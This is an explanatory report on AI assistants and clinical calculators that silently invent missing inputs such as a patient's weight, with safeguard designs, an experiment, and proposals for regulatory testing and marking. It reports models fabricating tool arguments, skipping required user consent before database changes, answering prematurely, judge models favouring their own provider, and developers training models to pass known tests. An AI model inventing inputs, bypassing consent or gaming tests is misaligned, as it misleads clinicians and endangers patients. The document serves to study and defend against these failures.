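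Exact matching rejects some correct values, because records don't always state an input in the form the calculator needs. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of tool calls in conversation, has a similarly strict rule that counts an airport code as invented unless somebody mentioned it. By that rule, a patient's age would count as invented if the record gives only a date of birth. To fix this, the model should quote the date of birth and code should work out the age.

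A second model can be an unreliable judge of whether each argument is right. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven such judges, setting each one's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct values overall. The judges accepted correct default values 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation, although they could read the defaults in the schema. In another test, the researchers removed the source of the right value from the judge's input but left a wrong value in view. All four judges tested this way tended to score the wrong value higher.

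A trained critic gives mixed results too. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one to check each call for unsupported arguments and other errors before it runs. Adding it to their 8-billion-parameter assistant raised the success rate on airline tasks from 9.5% to 20.5%, but lowered it on a small set of telehealth tasks from 37.5% to 32.5%. A critic is worth having as an extra check because it can detect that a quoted weight belongs to the patient's husband, which a text search can't. The text search should still determine whether the quote exists, because it gives the same result every time and can cover the whole record.

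### Units, ranges and a visible list of inputs

The model should pass each number to code with the unit it found, and the code should do the conversion. This prevents the invented conversions that Ocampo Osorio's team saw. Somebody has to list the units each input can have, and the model should ask for the unit if a number has none.

Code can also check whether a value is possible. This check would have stopped the insulin apps that read a blank as zero, but it would not catch a typical invented value. The limits should be wide enough for patients such as the 14 kg six-year-old, and the code should prompt the user to confirm an unusual value instead of rejecting it.

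Before it shows a result, the calculator should list every input with its source and date, so that the doctor can spot a wrong one. The list has to come from the arguments the calculator received, because the model's own summary might leave one out.

A developer could instead tell the model to confirm the inputs with the user, but some models skip that step. In simulated customer-service tasks, Zhao and colleagues checked whether models got explicit consent before each change to a database, as the written policy required. GPT-5.4 always did. Qwen3-14B got consent before only 29% of its changes in airline tasks and 34% in retail tasks. If the interface itself shows the inputs and waits for a click, the model can't skip confirmation. However, the click takes a second or two, and busy users may stop reading what they approve.

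### Refusing to run

The last safeguard is to withhold the result while an unknown input could still change the decision. The calculator computes the lowest and highest results the unknown inputs allow. If these fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, it lists the inputs that could change the decision instead of returning a number. It ignores unknowns that can't change the decision, so users don't have to fill in every field.

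How the software handles a refused call also affects the outcome. Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of handling a suspect call, such as one with a value that nobody had given the model. When software discarded the call and told the model to respond again without using a tool, the share of conversations that ended correctly fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. When software replaced the call with a fixed message declining to act, the share rose in 11 of 12, by up to 13 percentage points. The fixed message had an advantage, because it was used only in the turn where the benchmark's records showed that something was missing, while the retry often interrupted valid calls. A calculator that keeps its own list of unknown inputs has a similar advantage, provided the list is right.

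Refusing to calculate is a problem in an emergency, when a doctor may have to act before anyone can supply the missing input. The calculator can instead give a conditional answer, or assume the highest-risk category still possible and report that assumption. In Vera Zúñiga's test of the second option, the calculator put 10 to 13% of patients in too high a category when the simulated clinician was unreliable. Overestimating risk is usually safer than underestimating it, but it can lead to unnecessary tests or, for a drug that the kidneys clear, too small a dose.

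### One request through the calculator

This schema for a creatinine-clearance calculator puts most of these choices into practice:

```json
{
  "name": "creatinine_clearance",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["drug", "age", "sex", "weight", "creatinine"],
    "properties": {
      "drug":       {"$ref": "#/$defs/input"},
      "age":        {"$ref": "#/$defs/input"},
      "sex":        {"$ref": "#/$defs/input"},
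      "weight":     {"$ref": "#/$defs/input"},
      "creatinine": {"$ref": "#/$defs/input"}
    },
    "$defs": {
      "input": {
        "type": "object",
        "required": ["status"],
        "properties": {
          "status": {"enum": ["known", "unknown"]},
          "value":  {"type": ["number", "string"]},
          "unit":   {"type": "string"},
          "source": {"type": "string"},
          "quote":  {"type": "string"}
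        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The model must include all five inputs, but the only required field for each is its status, which can always be "unknown". If the status is "known", the code behind the schema also requires a value, a quote and, for measurements, a unit. The "source" field identifies the message or record entry that contains the quote, so that code can look up its date. The schema includes the drug because the cut-off depends on it. The hospital stores each drug's cut-off in the code, along with the kind of weight specified on its label.

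Suppose a doctor asks whether an 80-year-old woman with a creatinine of 106 µmol/L today needs the reduced dose of a particular drug. The drug's cut-off is 30 mL/min, based on actual weight.

1. The model calls the calculator. It marks the drug, age, sex and creatinine as known, copies the doctor's words for each, and marks the weight as unknown.
2. Code finds all four quotes in the message, checks the numbers against them and converts the creatinine to 1.2 mg/dL.
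3. Code computes the clearance for weights from 35 to 180 kg and gets 21 to 106 mL/min. The cut-off lies inside that range, so the calculator returns no result and names weight as the missing input.
4. The model calls the tool for asking. The screen shows a fixed question: "What does the patient weigh in kilograms, and did someone weigh her?" The doctor replies that she weighed 48 kg this morning.
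5. The model calls the calculator again and quotes the reply. The screen lists all five inputs with their sources, then the result: 28 mL/min, below the cut-off, so she needs the reduced dose.

If the model had entered 70 kg in step 1, it would have had no passage to quote. Code would have changed the weight to unknown, and the request would have continued from step 3. An ordinary calculator would have returned 41 mL/min, which would have put her on the full dose.

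The second half of the question in step 4 also matters, because an estimate of 48 kg that could be off by 10% would not settle the decision. If nobody can weigh her, the calculator can give one answer for weights below about 51 kg and another for weights above it.

### The "Unknown is not normal" experiment

Vera Zúñiga's September 2026 experiment is the most direct test of this kind of design. It used 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, 200 for each of six calculators: HEART, CURB-65, qSOFA, Cockcroft-Gault, and two scores for a suspected blood clot in the lungs, PERC and Wells. Each input had a 30% chance of being left out, and the cases were balanced so that half the notes left the risk category undetermined.

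Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, which contained traps such as values in other units and readings from an earlier visit. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then extracted the inputs. A program played the clinician and used the hidden facts of the case to answer questions.

The experiment compared five policies:

- **Ask for everything:** ask about every unknown input.
- **Bounds:** ask only about inputs that could change the category, one at a time.
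- **Bounds with confirmation:** also ask the clinician to confirm important values that the model was unsure it had read correctly, and put the most informative questions first.
- **Missing means normal:** treat every unmentioned finding as normal.
- **Agent:** let Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, read the note itself and decide when to ask, calculate or answer.

In the harder condition, the clinician couldn't answer 10% of questions, answered 5% wrongly and gave only a range for a quarter of the numbers. All figures except the number of questions are percentages of cases.

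| Policy | Right category | Questions per case | Premature answers | Risk category too low | Right category, unreliable clinician | Premature answers, unreliable clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for everything | 99.4 | 1.78 | 0 | 0.1 | 87.0 | 0 |
| Bounds | 99.4 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.1 | 87.0 | 0 |
| Bounds with confirmation | 99.7 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.1 | 87.2 | 0 |
| Missing means normal | 91.2 | 0.21 | 40.0 | 8.5 | 88.0 | 38.7 |
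| Agent | 99.6 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 83.5 | 2.7 |

Treating missing findings as normal put about one patient in twelve in too low a risk category. The bounds policy almost eliminated this error and required about half as many questions as asking for everything.

With the unreliable clinician, treating missing findings as normal scored highest because accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, and a policy that rarely asks rarely has to abstain. When that policy gave an answer, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with about 97% for the policies that asked questions through code. Their lower overall accuracy came mostly from cases where the clinician couldn't supply the one fact that mattered.

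The agent did as well as the code when the clinician was reliable. On 559 messy notes full of typos and abbreviations, it did slightly better, at 99.8% against 98.6%, because the small model misread more of them. Vera Zúñiga therefore doesn't claim that the modular design is more accurate than a capable agent. But when the clinician was unreliable, the agent answered prematurely in 2.7% of cases, or about 32 patients. The bounds policy's rate was zero by design, since the code cannot release a category while it classifies that category as open. A hospital would want this guarantee and can verify it by reading the code.

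The design also works with a model small enough to run on a laptop. Qwen3.5-9B marked as unknown 17% of the findings that the notes recorded as absent, so it asked more questions (1.23 per case), but it still reached 99.8%. Haiku sometimes made the opposite error and marked an unmentioned finding as absent, which explains most of its few wrong answers. Marking an uncertain finding as unknown is safer because it leads to a question, whereas wrongly marking it as absent can lead to a missed diagnosis.

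#### What the real case reports add

Vera Zúñiga also ran the extraction on 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the category, with 90% for PERC and 88% for Cockcroft-Gault but 19% for Wells and 13% for HEART. Treating missing findings as normal gave the right category for 69% of the reports overall and for 22% of those that needed a HEART score.

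These reports are a useful check on the synthetic notes, but they can't show how well the questions work because nobody was available to answer them. Some of the benchmark's reference answers are also wrong.

#### How far to trust it

The study has one author, an emergency physician who also reviewed the interpretations of the six scoring rules and the assumptions about patients. The synthetic notes are tidier than real ones, and they came from the same family of models as the Haiku extractor. A small comparison with notes written by Qwen suggested that using the same family added about 3 percentage points, so the 99.4% is probably optimistic.

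The reduction in questions is more likely to carry over, because it follows from the scoring rules. There were 34 to 49% fewer questions whether the chance of omission was 10%, 30% or 50%. The reduction would be smaller for most weight-based doses, where nearly every missing input matters.

### Too many questions

When a calculator asks too many questions, people learn to answer without thinking. When the system asked for everything, 48% of its questions could not have changed the category, compared with 9.5% of the agent's questions and none of the bounds policy's.

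An assistant can waste a user's time by asking irrelevant questions. *ASKTOACT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also lists asking for something the user has already stated, repeating an answered question, asking too vaguely, and failing to ask for everything the tool needs. Code that tracks the status of each input can prevent most of the repetition if the model has read the user's message correctly. Fixed wording that names the unit makes the question precise.

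Requests for confirmation can do more damage than questions about missing inputs, because the answer is nearly always yes. Vera Zúñiga varied the confidence Haiku needed in a value before the system accepted it without checking. With the threshold at 90%, the system requested about 18 confirmations in 1,200 cases and caught 9 errors. At 99%, it requested about 990 and caught 19. That is roughly 97 extra requests for each additional error caught, and few clinicians would still be reading carefully after so many. The simulated clinician never got tired, so the experiment can't show when real ones would start to confirm values without reading them.

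### Wrong answers and old values

A user can also answer a question wrongly, and most wrong answers look plausible. If the doctor types 58 kg instead of 48, the quote is genuine, the value is in range and the clearance comes out at 34 instead of 28. The best time to catch the error is when the result appears. If the screen shows "above the cut-off because she weighs more than 51 kg", the doctor can check that claim against the patient. The calculator can ask for confirmation only when an answer is close to the point where the decision changes.

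An outdated value is harder to catch because it was once correct. Suppose the woman's record contains a two-year-old clinic letter that gives her weight as 62 kg. The model quotes the letter exactly, so the grounding check passes and the quote makes the error more convincing. Her clearance comes out at 37 mL/min, and the calculator recommends the full dose without requesting more information.

The calculator should therefore limit how old each input can be, and treat anything older as unknown or as a range. Clinicians have to set these limits, since an adult's weight usually stays valid for longer than a child's, and creatinine can change within a day in someone who is acutely ill. Code should take the date from the record system where it can, because a model could invent a date as easily as a weight. Text that a user pastes into a chat often has no date, in which case the calculator has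 to ask for one.

Models have had particular trouble with values that change during a long conversation. *TOOLHAYSTACK* (Kwak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations of about 32 turns in which a user explicitly revised an earlier detail, such as a travel date. The best model got 40% of its tool calls right. GPT-4o got 32% right, down from 83% in short conversations without distractions. Those models are long out of date, but the risk remains for any assistant that works through a patient's whole stay in one conversation.

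Asking a second model whether the quote supports the value is a poor defence, because an old quote supports the old value. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong arguments whose values appeared earlier in the history and showed four judge models the genuine passages containing those values. Three judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of the arguments, while the largest accepted 2.

The same researchers got better results by having a second model read the full history without seeing the proposed value, then write down what the value should be and where it comes from. With this note, the judges that had preferred the visible wrong value ranked the right one higher in more than 98% of comparisons. Nobody has shown that this works for outdated weights or blood results, and the second model could take its value from the same outdated letter. But if it finds a newer weight that differs from the proposed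 one, that is a good reason for the calculator to ask.

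## How a regulator could test for the failure

A regulator has to test a commercial chatbot by leaving out an input, such as a patient's weight, and seeing what the chatbot does, because nobody can tell from a language model's parameters when it will invent the missing value. A hospital can check its own calculator by reading the code and confirming that it never releases a result the inputs don't determine. A regulator can insist on testing a chatbot only if it has legal power over the maker.

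### Who could require a test now

No regulator seems to require this test yet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is among the best placed to require it, because it reviews many medical devices before sale and software can be a device. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) lists the four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and its recommendations must go to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation without relying mainly on the software.

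Under the last condition, the FDA recommends in guidance reissued on 29 January 2026 that exempt software list its required inputs and show the professional any "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". One of its examples is a program that suggests treatments for kidney failure and indicates whether the patient's record lacked an expected input. A calculator that used 70 kg for a missing weight without showing that it had done so would not follow this advice.

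However, the advice isn't binding, and it describes software that the FDA would not review. A developer can decide for itself that its tool is exempt, so the agency may never see one that hides an invented input. If the FDA did find such a tool, it could argue that the tool is a device because a doctor can't review a weight the software never showed.

It is unclear whether the FDA will enforce its device rules on dose calculators for doctors. A program that recommends one specific treatment normally counts as a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. None of the FDA's examples of this exception involves calculating a dose. The exception doesn't cover software for time-critical decisions, though Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*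 (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the agency hasn't defined "time-critical".

Software that advises patients is a device, and the FDA's examples include a calculator for mealtime insulin, like the apps that ran with blank fields. General chatbots are harder to classify because their legal status depends on what the maker intends. OpenAI's marketing says that ChatGPT Health is not a diagnostic tool. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that such a statement isn't enough to escape regulation. But in January Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that software "simply providing information" could do so without FDA regulation as long as companies did not market it as medical-grade, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

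The FDA may change how it assesses devices that use generative AI. A discussion paper it published on 18 August 2026 suggests assessing them somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first with benchmarks and then with confirmation in clinical use. The expected evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The web page for FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper is not guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

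A test for missing inputs would fit the benchmark stage. In the paper, which Digital Health Insights quotes, the FDA doubts that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" suit generative AI. A chatbot's replies vary, but the calculation behind a dose has a short list of inputs and a right answer, so a regulator can still grade the calculation objectively.

Commenters disagree about who should be covered and who should pay for the evidence. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part risk scale but wants to leave out software that isn't legally a device. That would exclude any general chatbot that counts as non-medical. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible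 for safety and performance.

#### Outside US medicine

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency considers software that calculates doses likely to be a medical device. Here too, whether software counts as a device depends on the purpose its maker intends, so a general chatbot usually does not. Much decision software has long been in the lowest risk class, where makers declare their own compliance. The agency can investigate products already on the market, but no outside body has to test those in the lowest class before they are sold.

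The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to test them, specify the input data they need and make them resilient to errors and inconsistencies. That could cover cases where a user leaves out an input, though the Act doesn't mention them. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Existing device law applies in the meantime. Asking a general chatbot for a dose doesn't make it high-risk, and the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models don't require a test like this one.

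Building regulators mostly approve designs, not the software used to produce them. An official can ask an engineer where a floor load came from, but has no obvious power to make a chatbot company test its product. Clients, insurers and engineering firms could still demand test results before allowing an assistant on a project.

The clearest rule about missing facts is in finance, where a UK firm must not recommend an investment without enough information about the client. The Financial Conduct Authority can also order an authorised firm to commission a review by an outside expert, which could include a test of the firm's AI assistant. Neither the rule nor this power applies to a chatbot company that isn't an authorised firm.

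### Building the cases

The test itself has six steps:

1. Collect complete cases whose correct answers two people and a program have confirmed.
2. Make a version of each case for every input, with that input removed.
3. Compute the bounds for each version and label it determinable or undeterminable.
4. Give the complete and incomplete versions to the assistant in the form that the public or staff will use.
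5. Let a simulated user answer its questions, sometimes unhelpfully.
6. Record what the assistant did at each turn and how far its answer was from the truth.

Step 3 uses the same rule as ClinDet-Bench. The table applies it to two 80-year-old women who each weigh 48 kg and take a drug with a cut-off at a creatinine clearance of 30 mL/min. They differ only in their creatinine. The figures are the possible clearances in mL/min.

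| Input removed | Creatinine 1.2 mg/dL | Creatinine 2.5 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 14 |
| Age (18 to 100) | 19–58, undeterminable | 9–28, determinable |
| Sex | 28 or 33, undeterminable | 14 or 16, determinable |
| Weight (35 to 180 kg) | 21–106, undeterminable | 10–51, undeterminable |
| Creatinine (0.5 to 10 mg/dL) | 3–68, undeterminable | 3–68, undeterminable |

The labels differ between the two women, so a tester has to label each input separately for each woman. In the last row, where the creatinine is missing, the two women's messages are identical, so the test should count them as one case.

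Deleting an input is difficult because other details can reveal it. A message that no longer says "woman" may still say "she", and height and body mass index together reveal weight. Vera Zúñiga had a model write the notes for the "unknown is not normal" experiment, with instructions that ruled out such clues. Code and a second model checked every note, and only 22 of the 1,200 needed another attempt. If a drug on the list suggested a disease without confirming it, either "present" or "unknown" counted as correct.

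Cutting a message off partway produces poor test cases. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed the second half of the user's last message from medical conversations. In a check of 33 shortened messages, 24 broke off mid-word, which makes the gap obvious. Fourteen still contained enough information to answer, and seven were requests for rewriting or paperwork. Removing one named input and repairing the sentence takes more work, but it tests an omission that a real user is likely to make.

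Some test cases should leave out two or more inputs. In the qSOFA example, if the assistant assumed that either missing sign was normal, the other would seem not to matter. A test that removes only one input at a time would never catch that mistake.

### Running the test as people use the assistant

The tester should use the finished product, with its normal instructions, tools and connection to patient records. A score for the underlying model isn't enough, because a compulsory weight field can lead a model to enter a guess when it would otherwise have requested the patient's weight. The FDA is considering letting a model's developer submit a file about the model to the agency. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the filing would not authorise any use of the model, and a company that built a device on it would still have to show that the device was safe.

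The first message should read like an ordinary request and give no hint that something may be missing. A warning improves results, as the tests with flawed engineering problems showed, but most users won't include one. If a company offers a fast free version and a slower paid one, the tester should test both.

The simulated user can be a simple program that holds the hidden facts and answers only what the assistant asks. In some cases it should reply "I don't know", give a range, or give a wrong value. Vera Zúñiga fixed these replies in advance for each case and input, so that no assistant could outscore another because it happened to get a more helpful simulated clinician.

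When the user answers "I don't know" to a request for a patient's weight, a good assistant can give a conditional answer or abstain. Some assistants will correctly ask for the weight, fail to get it and then use 70 kg anyway, which a single-turn test can't detect.

#### What to record

The tester should count silent fills, premature answers and needless questions, including questions about information the user has already supplied. The tester should also measure how far each answer is from the one the hidden value gives.

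A reply can count under more than one of these measures. Suppose the message about the woman with a creatinine of 1.2 leaves out her sex, and the assistant replies, "Assuming she is female, give the reduced dose." That answer is premature, but it isn't a silent fill because it states the assumption. If the assistant makes the same assumption about the woman with a creatinine of 2.5 without saying so, the reply contains a silent fill but isn't premature.

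Code can check the tool-call arguments and find many of the missing inputs that the assistant filled in without saying so. If the reply gives only a dose, the tester can calculate the patient weight it implies. The tester needs to score each turn separately, so that a later correction doesn't hide an early guess.

The tester should report the share of doses more than 10% too high, the share more than 10% too low, and the largest error in each direction, rather than an average error, in which overdoses and underdoses cancel out. The error can be measured as the shortfall in strength for a beam and as the amount of money for a tax return.

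### How many cases are enough

Suppose an assistant passes every case. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an assistant makes no errors in n test cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, as long as that bound is small. No failures in 300 cases gives a bound of about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. After 30 cases with no failures, the failure rate could still be almost 10%.

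A test that requires a perfect score on a small sample can often fail good assistants. An assistant with a 1% failure rate would pass each of the three tests in the table at most 5% of the time. The last three columns show how often an assistant would pass at different true failure rates.

| Independent cases | Failures allowed | Passes at 1% | Passes at 0.5% | Passes at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
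| 300 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3% | 44% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 3% | 92% | Over 99% |

With 300 cases, an assistant with a failure rate one-fifth of the limit would still fail the test almost half the time, and its maker could fairly object. A better test would use 1,000 cases and allow up to four failures. The regulator must fix both numbers in advance, because a maker that can keep adding cases until the result looks good will eventually pass.

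Running one case many times doesn't supply independent cases. If a tester runs 30 cases ten times each and the assistant always behaves the same way on a given case, the 300 results count as only 30 independent results. The usual correction divides the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per case and ρ is how strongly those runs agree, from 0 to 1. With ten runs per case and a ρ of 0.5, 300 results count as about 55, so even with no failures the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%. Testing several versions of one patient's case causes the same problem.

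Repeated runs are useful for measuring how erratic an assistant is. A tester can run each case five times and count the case as one failure if any run fails. This is stricter than running each case once and doesn't inflate the sample size.

The bound also applies only to the kind of case the tester sampled. Afrasyab used the first 50 conversations in a public set, which may not resemble the rest. A regulator should draw cases at random from a realistic mix of requests and set a separate sample size for each field, since testing 1,000 drug dose calculations reveals little about how the assistant handles beam calculations.

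### From a test score to expected harm

A failure rate on incomplete cases isn't the rate at which requests go wrong, because many requests include everything and some guesses do no damage. The share that go wrong is roughly

share with a missing input × share of those filled silently × share of those fills that change the decision

This example uses 39%, from the small study of children's prescriptions, as the share of requests that lack an input. If the assistant fills 10% of those gaps silently and half of those fills change the decision, the result is 0.39 × 0.10 × 0.50, or about 2% of all requests. In 1,000 requests, 390 would lack an input, the assistant would silently fill the gap in 39, and about 20 would lead to a wrong decision.

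These rates are illustrative. The 39% comes from prescriptions, not from messages to an assistant, and the other two figures are assumptions. If only 10% of requests lacked an input, about 5 in 1,000 would go wrong. If the rate stayed at 39% but the assistant filled in half of the missing inputs, nearly 100 in 1,000 would go wrong.

The third figure depends on what counts as a wrong decision. If a dose counts as wrong only when it is more than 20% off, about 35% of fills based on an age formula would be wrong, and the total would fall from 2% to 1.4%. A regulator could set the limit at 10% for a drug with little margin for error and set a higher limit for a safer one.

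A regulator can also use the formula to turn a test result into a limit on harm. If an assistant makes no silent fills in 300 independent incomplete cases, its fill rate is below about 1%. With the other figures unchanged, silent fills would then cause errors in at most about 2 requests in 1,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on the drug and on how many errors a pharmacist would catch, which this calculation leaves out.

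### Who should mark the test

Using a language model to mark replies is cheap, but the choice of model can change the result. In Afrasyab's study, published in July 2026, four models each replied to the same 50 shortened conversations. A reply failed if it gave a confident, definite answer as though nothing were missing. GPT-5.5 marked all the replies, including its own, and then the other three models marked them too. The table shows the percentage of replies that failed.

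| Model tested | Marked by GPT-5.5 | Marked by the three models from other providers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 30 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28 | 33 |

GPT-5.5 came second by its own marking and third when models from other providers marked it. A different set of three judges marked each row of the last column, so those figures aren't a fair ranking either.

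Part of the difference came from GPT-5.5 being lenient with all the models. Once this was adjusted for, its replies still did about 10 percentage points better when it was the judge, though for GPT-5.5 alone that could be chance. Across all four models, the link between judge and provider was statistically significant (p = 0.04), the lowest value this test could give with only 24 ways to pair judges and models. Because the study included only one model from each company, it can't show whether a judge favours its own company's models or just a familiar style of writing.

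The result also depended on which human rated the replies. Two independent clinicians marked 50 of the replies without knowing which model wrote them. One rated 52% appropriate and the other 70%, and they disagreed on 13 replies. The four judge models approved between 66% and 84% of the same replies. The stricter clinician rejected about one in four of the replies that all four judge models approved.

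Some of the clinicians' disagreement may be about policy. One doctor may want an assistant to ask for the missing input before it gives any advice, while another may accept conditional advice if the assistant states what is unknown. The study used a single pass-or-fail rule, so a careful conditional answer could fail. A regulator can avoid this by deciding beforehand how to score each of the five responses to a missing input.

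If the judge is lenient, finding no failures is also weaker evidence that the failure rate is low. The stricter clinician rejected 24 of the 50 replies, and GPT-5.5 caught only 7 of those (29%). If a judge with that detection rate found no failures in 300 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3.4%, compared with 1% for a judge that catches every failure. By the other clinician's standard, GPT-5.5 caught 6 of 15 failures, which gives a limit of about 2.5%.

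These figures come from one small study with a conflict of interest. Afrasyab founded the company that paid for it and was the third human rater. But the two independent clinicians' marks are enough to show the disagreement, and all the judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician.

The maker should therefore not mark its own assistant, and neither should a model from the same provider. Code should do as much of the marking as possible. It can check whether a reply gives a dose when the case lacks the information needed to calculate one, and whether a tool call contains a weight that nobody supplied. This makes a calculation test much less vulnerable to biased marking than a test of open medical conversation.

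Some questions still need judgement, such as whether an assumption was clear enough for a parent to notice. Two clinicians or engineers independent of the maker should mark a random sample of the replies that raise these questions, including some that the model judges passed. If the regulator must use model judges for the rest, it could pass a reply only if judges from several providers all pass it. In Afrasyab's sample, GPT-5.5 alone passed 17 replies that the stricter clinician rejected, and that rule reduced the number to 8. The regulator should publish the human raters' disagreement along with the score.

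### Objections to a required test

Developers can train a model to pass a known test. Keeping a case secret helps only the first time it is used, because the maker of a hosted assistant receives every message the tester sends. The regulator should publish the rules and a few examples, write new cases for each round, and retire the ones it has used. A program can easily produce new cases by varying the numbers, wording and missing inputs.

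Training a model for the test serves the test's purpose if the model learns to work out which missing inputs matter and ask for them. The risk is that it learns only a narrow rule, such as always asking for a child's weight, and still guesses other inputs, such as creatinine. Each round of testing should therefore include some calculators that no earlier round used.

An update can also make a test result out of date. GPT-5.4, for example, asked for missing tool arguments far less often than GPT-5. A pass should apply to one version of the product, and the maker should repeat the test after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools. Between full tests, a daily run of 50 cases would catch a jump to a 10% failure rate more than 99% of the time, but a rise to 2% only about 64% of the time, so it can't replace the full test.

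Strict marking could encourage assistants to ask about everything. An assistant that asked for every input in every case would never give a premature answer, but clinicians would soon stop using it. Watanabe and colleagues point out that most earlier research treated any missing information as a reason to abstain, which would reward such an assistant. The regulator can prevent this by setting a separate limit on needless questions and abstentions in the determinable cases. Averaging the two error rates would not work, because an assistant could offset dangerous guesses by answering easy cases quickly.

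The limits on premature answers and needless questions needn't be equal. For a sedative dose, a regulator might allow premature answers in 1% of cases where the answer can't be determined, and needless questions in 20% of cases where it can. For a rough estimate of a loan payment, it could allow more premature answers and fewer needless questions. These choices weigh harm against convenience, and the regulator should explain them openly.

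### Testing before release and reports afterwards

Testing an assistant before release can reveal cases that incident reports miss, where it fills in a missing input without telling the user, because the tester knows the patient weight that was withheld. But the test uses invented cases and a simulated user, so it can't show how often real people leave inputs out or what happens to the patient.

Incident reports come from real use, but they arrive slowly. Suppose 20 requests in 1,000 go wrong and staff recognise and report one in a hundred of those errors. There would be about one report for every 5,000 requests. At the 10% rate assumed earlier, a test with 300 incomplete cases would find about 30 silent fills before any patient was involved.

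Legal duties to report have the same gaps as the powers to test. US device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA, but this duty doesn't cover chatbots that aren't legally devices. The FDA's discussion paper covers monitoring after release, but only for devices.

A hospital could fill part of the gap by sampling real conversations. While protecting patients' privacy, it could take random requests from its own assistant's log and check whether each contained the required inputs. If 39% were incomplete, about 770 requests would yield 300 incomplete ones. Reviewers could count how often the assistant filled in a missing value without saying so, and could replace the borrowed 39% with a measured rate. They often couldn't calculate the size of the error, because the log may not include the true value of the missing input, such as the patient's weight.

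A serious incident can reveal a kind of omission that the test's designers never thought of. When a hospital confirms such an incident, it should send the regulator the original message, with identifying details removed, and the missing value. The regulator can then add versions of that case to the next round of testing and find out whether other assistants make the same mistake.
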